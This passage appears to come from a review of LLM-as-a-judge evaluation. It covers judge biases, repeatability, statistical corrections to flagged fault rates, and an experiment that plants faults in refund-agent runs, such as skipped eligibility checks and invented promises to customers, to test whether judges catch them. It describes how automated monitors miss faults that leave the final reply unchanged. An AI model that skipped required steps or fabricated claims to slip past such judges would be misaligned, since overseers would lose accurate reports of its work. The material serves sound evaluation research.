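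Judges probably favour longer answers because this shortcut often picks the right one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes that more informative answers are usually longer. The paper also gives a simple test for this bias, which works on any set of pairs with known winners. The test subtracts the judge's accuracy when the better answer is shorter from its accuracy when the better answer is longer.

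No remedy in Soumik's comparison reduced length bias in every model. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before its verdict raised its length-bias score from −0.04 to +0.26. Researchers can instead correct the results afterwards. AlpacaEval, a widely used chatbot ranking, has a version that adjusts win rates for length, and the statistical model of Katoch and colleagues corrects for length, position and self-preference together. Such corrections need very little computing compared with a round of judging, but they may also lower the scores of answers that are longer because they are more complete.

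### The judge's own text

Self-preference, or self-enhancement bias, is a judge model's tendency to favour text it wrote. Zheng and colleagues did not establish this bias, although many papers, including *DIAL*, cite them for it. In their study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They concluded that they could not determine whether the bias exists, because the data were limited and the differences small.

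Self-preference is hard to measure mainly because a strong model often writes the better answer and is then right to prefer it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) allows for this by using human votes on Chatbot Arena conversations as the standard. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. This 52-point difference was the largest among the eight models tested.

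Even this gap may not all be favouritism. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the few it lost were probably close or unusual cases, on which any judge would make more mistakes. A judge may also miss the flaws in its own answer for the same reason it produced them.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate a judge's favouritism towards its own answers from poor judgment. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measure how often the judge still votes for its own. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measure how often the judge votes for that one. They count only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

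For example, on 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave a wrong answer and the reference answer was right. When judging between the two, it chose its own answer with an average probability of 62%. When its answer was replaced with another model's wrong answer, the probability was about 43%. So about 19 points were self-preference, and the rest was a failure to recognise a wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same test, self-preference was close to zero.

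Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured disappeared, and 44% of the experiments showed no self-preference or a reverse preference. The remaining self-preference was strongest in larger models. The results held when the team used only stand-ins that had made the same mistake as the judge. But most of the judges were fairly old open models, and for subjective tasks such as translation, other language models decided which answer was worse.

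One proposed cause of self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that the better a model was at recognising its own news summaries, the more it preferred them. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary comparisons with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and found that both models were about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's. This leaves much less favouritism for self-recognition to explain, though the models may still recognise their summaries.

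Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word. A model's own text has low perplexity for that model. Most of the open models they examined favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and by similar amounts whether or not the judge had written them. They couldn't check GPT-4 because its probabilities were not available. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should also favour text from models that write as it does. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists several studies in which judges favoured models from the same family or with similar behaviour.

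Studies from 2026 still disagree about how much judges favour their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that most of its ten judges scored their own work higher than other work, but the difference was not significant after accounting for the quality of the work and differences between judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. It used ranks because a lenient judge gives every answer a high score. In the CALM study, Qwen2 gave its own answers 7.64 out of 10 while other judges gave them 6.58, which could be favouritism or leniency. Ranks rule out leniency, but they don't show whether the judge would have overrated another model's answer as much if it contained the same medical mistake.

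The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different family than the models under test. This requires no extra calls, but it is difficult when a leaderboard covers every major family. A panel of judges dilutes each one's preferences, though each added judge requires another call. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that a panel doesn't remove preferences that all the judges share. Wataoka and colleagues propose giving a judge less weight on text that is unusually predictable to it, but they haven't tested this. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results in Roytburg and colleagues' experiments and made several Qwen models favour themselves more.

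### Formatting, tone and borrowed authority

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. The judges compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type, and saw each pair in both orders. On the scale used for length, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

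These preferences would be reasonable if readers shared them. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Claude 83% and GPT-4o 53%. The human sample is very small, and one of the two was Soumik, but the gap between the people and the Gemini models is large. The preference was strongest for maths and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, so the judges may be exaggerating a real advantage of structured text. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Conversion needs no extra judging calls, but it is the wrong choice if good formatting is part of the task.

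A fluent answer can sometimes earn a good score almost by itself. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had models score answers to questions about images, then removed both the question and the image. The scores GPT-5.1 gave fell by only a fifth of the possible amount, while those Gemini 3 Pro gave fell by nearly all of it.

The judges in the CALM study also generally preferred a neutral answer to an emotional version of the same answer. They penalized fearful versions most and cheerful ones least.

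A confident tone affects judges differently when it comes from a third party. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added notes about the work under review to the prompts of tool-using judges. A note that stated a fault as fact influenced them far more than a request to check for it. The effect grew as the wording went from "might" to "definitely", and it was greatest when the note was attributed to an expert in the field. False criticism generally harmed their judgments more than false praise did.

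CALM tests the influence of authority by adding an invented citation to an answer. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85% of its verdicts, compared with 86% when nothing changed, but ChatGPT kept only 66%, compared with 91%. Invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web addresses. CALM tests the influence of majority opinion by claiming in the prompt that, for example, 90% of people prefer one of the answers. Claude 3.5 was the most robust judge overall, but it had the worst result of the six judges on this test, keeping only 61% of its verdicts, compared with 92% when nothing changed. The size of the claimed majority made little difference in CALM, but *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) cites experiments in which models changed their answers more readily as the majority grew.

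*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports a similar set of tests from October 2026, which suggest that judges have become better at ignoring majorities but not at ignoring citations. None of the five current LLM judges showed a clear bias towards the claimed majority, but three responded to an invented citation on the worse answer. When the citation was on the better answer, all five changed 26 to 35 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 7 and 14 for two older judges. A judge that already prefers the better answer can only change its verdict against it, so newer judges apparently mark answers down for a doubtful source. They may well be right to do so, since an invented source is a real fault. Averaged over twelve tests, the typical 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

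Judges' explanations don't reliably reveal these biases. Judges in the CALM study sometimes openly praised fake citations. But *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled answers as coming from an expert, an ordinary person, a language model or an unknown source, and the judges favoured them in that order while almost never mentioning the label. They also favoured answers labelled as recent. It is safer to remove names, dates and other people's votes from the prompt. For cues that have to stay, Ye and colleagues suggest using an extra model call to check the judging prompt for bias. In their trial, this detected 84% of the authority cues and at least 92% of the majority cues.

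### Comparing the remedies

In a comparison published in April 2026, Soumik tested nine ways of prompting and combining judges, including a plain prompt, with five models released between May 2024 and May 2025. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched the reference verdicts on the 400 MT-Bench pairs and on about 200 LLMBar pairs. The combined method asks for criterion scores and step-by-step reasoning in one prompt, then repeats the call with the pair in reverse order. It costs about twice as much as a plain call. Soumik counts reasoning as a single call, although it makes the response longer.

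| Judge (MT-Bench / LLMBar, %) | Plain prompt | Order swap | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
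| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

Asking for reasoning first is the safest of these choices, because it didn't lower agreement for any judge on either test. The combined method gave the best MT-Bench results for three judges. On LLMBar, however, it lowered Llama's result by 13 points, and its tie rule has the same drawback as plain swapping. A rubric alone changed MT-Bench results by only −1 to +2 points and lowered Llama's LLMBar result by 8.

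Claude Sonnet 4 improved most. With the plain prompt it declared 98 ties, close to the human raters' 97, but evidently often on the wrong pairs. Having it reason first cut its ties to 14 and raised its agreement by 7 points. The combined method also made it more consistent, leaving 50 ties compared with 131 for swapping alone. These two gains and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 7.5 points from the combined method were the only MT-Bench improvements that remained significant after correcting for the 20 comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, no method made a detectable difference, though a sample of 400 could easily miss effects below 4 or 5 points.

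The prompt mattered more than the price of the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method had the highest MT-Bench agreement, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method cost about 15 times as much and had slightly lower agreement.

Higher agreement with people didn't always come with less bias. Reasoning first reduced the preference for markdown, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude, but the combined method raised Claude's to +0.73. The combined method also made four of the five judges favour longer answers more, including the two that had shown no such preference with a plain prompt. Claude's length score went from −0.12 to +0.14, while its agreement with people rose by 11.5 points.

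## How repeatable are its scores, and can its errors be corrected for?

A judge's errors are partly random and partly biased, and averaging many calls reduces only the random part. An evaluator can measure the random part by running the judge again, but measuring bias requires reference verdicts, usually from people. With enough reference verdicts, the evaluator can estimate the true fault rate of a large batch of work from the judge's imperfect verdicts, though this saves less human labelling than one might hope.

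### Asking the same question twice

How often a judge repeats its verdict depends partly on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model nearly always picks the most probable token. Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges several times at this setting. On a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time, the judges averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

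*Rating Roulette* (2025) found much less stability on MT-Bench. Even the most consistent judge there, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Temperature may explain some of the gap, since Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. Other results suggest a smaller effect. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed only 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the difficulty of the pairs mattered far more than temperature. A small Qwen3 model had an instability score of about 0.13 on easy pairs and 0.38 on hard ones, and neither score changed by more than 0.01 between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9.

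Averages over many items are much steadier than single verdicts. For *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, a judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 10% and 14% of the answers did not get the same score every time, but no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small variations can still matter when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had GPT-4o mini repeat its scoring ten times on 200 items per task. The resulting uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, so the paper recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

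A repeatable judge can still be wrong. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias but was also the most repeatable, at 0.992. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs, but its agreement with a second judge was only 0.627 on a chance-corrected scale, so at least one of the two was consistently wrong.

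### Stricter judges, new wording, new versions

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured these sources of variation together. Twelve models each marked 977 Portuguese exam essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table divides up the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ.

| Source of the differences | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| The essays and the topics set | 60.2% |
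| Some judges are stricter than others | 16.7% |
| Judges disagree about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| The same judge changes its mark when asked again | 7.8% |

The twelve judges varied widely in strictness. On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below it. Correlation with the human marks doesn't measure this difference, because it stays the same when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

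The wording of the rubric also matters. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the order of 11 judges from lenient to strict hardly changed. The reported rank correlation was 0.89, which means that 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped places. With English essays and a paraphrased English rubric, the correlation was 0.56, which means that 12 pairs swapped. Stability under rewording doesn't prove quality either, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly stable. Soumik cites a test called JudgeSense, which rephrases judging prompts, and in which eight of nine judges tended to pick the first answer whatever its content.

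Judges may also use the scale differently from people. On two of four sets of English essays, they compressed it, marking strong essays down by more than weak ones. They did the opposite on a third set and showed neither pattern on the fourth. Adding a fixed number of points to every mark can't correct compression. When a judge marks several criteria in one call, strength on one criterion also tends to raise its marks on the others. Asking for each criterion in a separate call roughly halved this effect among the cheaper judges, but took five calls instead of one.

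A new model version can shift every score at once. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and strictness changed significantly in every pair.

| Change of judge | Shift in the average mark (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

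A school that upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would see its pupils' marks fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. Keeping the old version isn't always possible, as happened when the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study. The school can check for a shift by having the new version re-mark a fixed set of essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the fifth, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100.

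### When several verdicts are better than one

Averaging repeated calls reduces only the random variation in the last row of the variance table, which typically shifts a mark by about 43 points. Averaging nine calls cuts that to about 14, but Sonnet 4.6 would still be 189 points too strict. Much of the random variation also comes from the temperature, so lowering it achieves some of the same benefit without extra calls.

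A panel of different models can also cancel out differences in strictness if some members are too strict and others too lenient. But on all four sets of Sunkavalli's English essays, all 11 judges marked lower than the trained human raters, and the panel's average was too low by about 19% of the score range. The two human raters differed from each other by 1% or less.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a panel's effect depends on its voting rule. Suppose three judges each have a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and make mistakes independently.

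| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 40% | 5% |
| At least two of three must flag the run | 35% | 0.7% |
| One flag is enough | 78% | 14% |

In this example, a majority vote lowers recall because each judge misses more than half of the faults. It helps only with the kind of case each judge usually gets right, which here is the faultless runs. Treating a run as faulty if any judge flags it nearly doubles recall, but also nearly triples the false alarms.

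Real judges share many of their errors, so real panels gain less than this. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, all 14 judges missed some of the same invalid comments, which no voting rule could have caught. Soumik cites one study in which diverse panels improved reliability and another in which adding more perspectives amplified some biases.

### From the flagged share to the true fault rate

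An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can use its verdicts to estimate the true share of faulty cases. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). It uses the judge's recall and its specificity, which is the share of faultless cases the judge passes (one minus the false-alarm rate).

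The flagged runs are a mixture of real faults and false alarms. If f is the true fault rate, then

flagged share = recall × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

f = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If the online shop's judge flags 10% of refund runs, with a recall of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95, the true fault rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.35, or about 14%. In 1,000 runs, about 143 would then be faulty. The judge would flag 57 of those and 43 of the 857 faultless ones, for a total of 100, which matches the 10% flag rate.

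With these error rates, the judge's raw share understates the fault rate when more than about 8% of runs are faulty and overstates it when fewer are.

The weak point of this correction is its reliance on estimates of recall and specificity. The table shows the corrected fault rate for the same 10% of flagged runs.

| | Specificity 0.92 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.30 | 9% | 20% | 29% |
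| Recall 0.40 | 6% | 14% | 21% |
| Recall 0.50 | 5% | 11% | 17% |

Three points of specificity change the answer more than ten points of recall, because most runs are faultless and even a low false-alarm rate produces many flags. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the combined uncertainty:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − f)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + f² × r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r + s − 1)²

Here p is the flagged share among n runs, r is the recall measured on m₁ faulty runs, and s is the specificity measured on m₀ faultless ones. If the shop has 1,000 judged runs and measured the error rates on 100 faulty and 100 faultless runs, the 95% interval around the 14% is about 2% to 27%. Lee and colleagues show how to narrow such intervals by dividing the labels unevenly between faulty and faultless runs. In this example, the best split has two to three times as many faultless runs as faulty ones.

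The shop would do better to ignore the judge and have people check 200 randomly chosen runs. If they found 14% faulty, the interval would be about 9% to 19%. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, a judge with equal recall and specificity needs more than about 85% on both before correcting its scores can give a better estimate than using the same human labels directly. Just above that level, the corrected estimate is better only when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier test for the judge.

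The correction is more attractive when an evaluator can reuse the labels. If recall and specificity stay the same, the shop can measure them once and correct the flagged share every month, even as the fault rate changes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's recall (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%) on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, then applied the correction to a set of 65,704 pairs to estimate how many were similar.

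### When the correction breaks down

If the shop's judge flags nothing, the formula gives (0 + 0.95 − 1)/0.35, a fault rate of −14%. Researchers usually replace negative results with zero, as the study of reviewers did whenever the flagged share was below 3.2%, but that zero isn't evidence that the work is faultless. A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate should flag about 5% of runs even if none is faulty, so a long series without a flag suggests that the measured error rates don't apply to these runs. A judge that never flags anything has a recall of zero, and the absence of flags is compatible with any fault rate, as *Catching One in Five* notes of its ordering agent.

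The correction also fails when the denominator is close to zero. The denominator, recall plus specificity minus one, equals recall minus the false-alarm rate and is known as Youden's J. When J is zero, the judge flags faulty and faultless runs equally often, so the flagged share doesn't depend on how many runs are faulty. When J is just above zero, the formula magnifies small errors. A one-point error in the flagged share shifts the estimate by about 3 points if J is 0.35, and by 20 points if J is 0.05. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore requires J to differ from zero, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends publishing J and its uncertainty beside any corrected result.

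### Adding a few human labels to many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the unstable division. People label a random sample of the runs the judge assesses. The evaluator then adds the average difference on that sample, human score minus judge score, to the judge's overall result.

Suppose the judge flags 10% of 10,000 refund runs. People check 200 of them and find 15% faulty, while the judge flagged 11% of those 200. The judge was 4 points too low on the sample, so the estimate is 10% + 4% = 14%. The same sum can start from the human labels:

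estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all runs − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is 15% + (10% − 11%) = 14%. The judge's verdicts indicate that the sample had a slightly higher share of suspicious runs than the whole batch, so the evaluator lowers the human figure by one percentage point.

A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. The better the judge's verdicts track the human ones, the larger λ is. A useless judge does little harm, because λ falls to about zero and the estimate is then simply the human rate. However, the labels must come from the same mix of cases as the batch. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the fault rate differs between the labelled runs and the rest, whereas Rogan-Gladen tolerates this as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

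### How many labels can a judge save?

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. An evaluator who would need 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

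The proof has two steps. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited verdicts, the human labels are worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the system's own score, which gives a factor of at most 2. Under this condition the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are faults to find. If an agent fails on 5% of tasks and the judge is wrong about 6%, its verdicts blur the very thing they are supposed to measure.

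The result applies to yes-or-no scores, a random sample of labels and methods that use only the scores, not the content of each case. It also treats the judge's agreement rate and the system's score as comparable, which makes most sense when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. If judging is much easier, the judge can be more accurate than the system and reduce the number of labels needed by more. In an extension of the result, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could cut that number to a quarter.

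These are upper limits, and the saving can be much smaller. The shop's judge agrees with the truth on 87% of runs, slightly above the agent's success rate of 86%. But ρ² is only about 0.17, so adding its verdicts to 200 human labels is as useful as having 240 labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that even a judge with 99% agreement might save nothing. In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, yes-or-no verdicts multiplied the effective number of human labels by less than 2, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, but the factor was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

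Skipping the human labels is risky when models are close. A judge with 85% agreement can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so without further assumptions we can only trust it to rank models that differ by more than 30 points. The judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose several models each correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, each of those extra correct answers counts as a mistake, so the best model ranks last.

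### What remains uncorrected

Both methods correct an average but not the individual verdicts. The shop can learn that about 143 of its 1,000 runs are faulty, but the judge flagged only 57 of those, and the shop still can't tell which of the 900 unflagged runs are the other 86. Adjusting individual scores has limits too. With a pass mark of 600 points, Nova Lite, one of Sunkavalli's strictest judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Shifting its marks by its average error on 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but 16% of all essays then passed when they should have failed.

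The labels also have to come from the same kind of case as the outputs being corrected. In *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a small Qwen model chose between good answers and deliberately damaged copies. It was right 84% of the time in Hindi and 66% in Swahili, so error rates measured in one language would give wrong corrections in the other, though the test used only ten original answers per language. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its correction that allows error rates to differ between groups of outputs. Correcting for a known bias carries a similar risk. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, adjusting for length made it harder to find the best summaries in a collection where longer ones really were better.

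A judge's error rates can differ between two models that answer the same questions. Fiedler used Mistral Large to judge answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
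| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the comparison worse than no correction, and the interval was too narrow to reveal the error. Using separate rates for each model avoided this false precision, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval did not contain the true difference.

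## What can a judge not learn from the final answer?

Statistical correction cannot fix a judge that flags faulty and faultless runs equally often. This happens whenever a fault does not change the material the judge reads. The main argument against using LLM judges on agents starts from this point. Experiments support that argument for judges that read only the final answer, but it is much weaker against judges that read the steps.

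### The argument from missing evidence

In the kettle refund, an agent that skips the identity check can still pay the $80 and send the usual reply. The argument generalises from such cases:

1. An agent can break a requirement that concerns a step, such as the identity check.
2. Some of these breaches leave the final answer unchanged.
3. A judge that reads only the request and the final answer then receives exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the faultless one, so it has no basis for giving them different verdicts.

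If the judge's output is partly random, its two verdicts may still differ, but it is equally likely to flag either run.

Whether a breach changes the final answer depends on the agent. An agent that refunds the wrong amount may also state the wrong amount in its reply, and a judge could notice that. We can conclude from the argument that some faults are invisible to a judge that sees only the final answer, but we have to observe agents to learn how common those faults are.

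Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, argue that current methods are inadequate for agents because they either look only at final outcomes or need too much human labour. They liken judging only outcomes to assessing a student by multiple-choice test. They also object that a success rate doesn't show a developer where the agent went wrong. They propose using an agent as the judge, and tested this on DevAI, their set of 55 AI-development tasks. Bian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Know Until You Click*, write that LLM-as-a-judge can assess only the static final result, not the development process or intermediate outputs. Their alternative, RealDevWorld, has an agent click through the finished application.

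The argument doesn't support this as a general claim about LLM judges. An evaluator can include the agent's plan, tool calls and results in the prompt, so that the judge's input differs between the faulty and faultless runs. The argument also doesn't apply to a judge that can query the payment system. It concerns what an evaluator chooses to show the judge, and doesn't establish how well a judge would use the steps if it had them.

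### A refund desk with planted faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated refund desk. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and say only what the records support in its reply. The simulated payment system pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, as a real one would.

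A fixed script, correct by design, produced 100 correct runs of six steps each. To make a faulty run, a program changed one thing in a correct run and replayed the run, so that every tool result came from the simulation. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, without needing human labels.

The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model. In one set-up it read only the request and the final reply, with instructions not to treat unseen steps as evidence of a failure. In the other it read every step and had to check each one against the procedure.

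Mohammadi's main measure is paired discrimination. Each faulty run has a parent, the correct run from which the program made it, and

paired discrimination = flag rate on the faulty runs − flag rate on their parents

A score of 1 means the judge flags every faulty run and none of the parent runs. A score of 0 means planting the fault didn't change how often the judge flagged the run. The formula resembles Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate, but it compares matched runs. A judge therefore can't raise its score by flagging runs merely because they involve the kind of case where a fault happens to occur.

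The table gives recall, with paired discrimination in brackets.

| Planted fault | End state | Reply | Judge reads the reply only | Judge checks each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order twice and never reads the policy | Correct | Unchanged | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | Correct | Unchanged | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds the full price without the eligibility check | Correct in half the runs | Unchanged | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
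| Refunds the full price although a fee applies | Wrong | Unchanged | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Wrong | Changed | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Correct | Changed | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |
| No fault (false-alarm rate) | Correct | – | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge detected none of the refunds paid without a check, although recall alone would suggest it caught three in four. Where the reply was unchanged, it gave the faulty run and its parent the same verdict, stated confidence and explanation in all 151 pairs for which both verdicts were available.

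The judge achieved its recall by flagging certain kinds of reply, whether or not anything was wrong. Among the faultless runs, it flagged 13 of the 17 full-price refunds, 10 of the 17 refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of the 16 cases where the customer already had the money, and none of the other 50. Skipped checks and wrong amounts can occur only when a refund is due, and the judge raised most of its flags in those cases. It caught a smaller share of the two lookup faults because they can occur in any kind of case.

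In October, Mohammadi repeated the test with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the four invisible faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

Recall is still misleading when the faults are divided by seriousness. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong end state and 45% of those that didn't, so it seemed to miss mainly the harmless ones. But its paired discrimination was +0.39 and +0.05 respectively, and all of it came from the two faults that change the reply. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is an extreme example. It checked each step and had a recall of 99%, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, and its paired discrimination was just below zero.

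### Was it the evidence or the instructions?

The two set-ups differed in what the judge read and also in what it had to do. In October, Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations, after publishing predictions for the results. These are the paired discrimination scores for the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged:

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
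| Reads every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

No instruction helped when the model couldn't see the steps. (The −0.01 comes from one pair where the model gave different verdicts on identical prompts.) The instruction made a large difference once the steps were included. When told to judge only the reply, the model still flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 lookups of invented products and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. The evidence for the cases it missed was in the prompt, but the evaluator had wrongly asked only about the reply.

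Invented promises differ in that the false sentence is in the reply, which both judges read. In one run the agent added, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no record mentions a subscription. The step-checking judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. Overall, it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, and in at least 11 of those it mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it. Eight of the nine it caught had the same wording, an apology with a €10 voucher, so its 18% recall mostly reflects how often that sentence appeared.

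A simple program with eight rules, such as "no refund without a passed eligibility check", caught every fault of four types at almost no cost. It missed all the invented promises, because it didn't check the reply, and all the repeated order lookups, because no rule specified the order of the steps. A stricter rule that required the script's exact sequence caught the repeated lookups. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original eight rules had passed, many of them only because the agent had escalated a case more than once.

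### When faults are rare

Three-quarters of the test runs were faulty, far more than a working agent would produce. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, with the same mix of fault types.

If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, the judge that sees only the reply would catch 31 of them, given its overall recall of 61%. With its false-alarm rate of 33%, it would also flag 314 of the 950 good runs. Of the 345 flagged runs, 31 would be faulty, a precision of 9%, compared with 5% for flagging runs at random.

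The step-checking judge, with a recall of 86%, would catch 43 of the faulty runs and raise no false alarms, for a precision of 100%. But a judge with a true false-alarm rate of 3.6% could still pass 100 good runs in a row by chance. At that rate, it would raise 34 false alarms and its precision would be about 55%. A shop would need to test the judge on far more than 100 good runs before relying on the 100% figure.

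### How far the result carries

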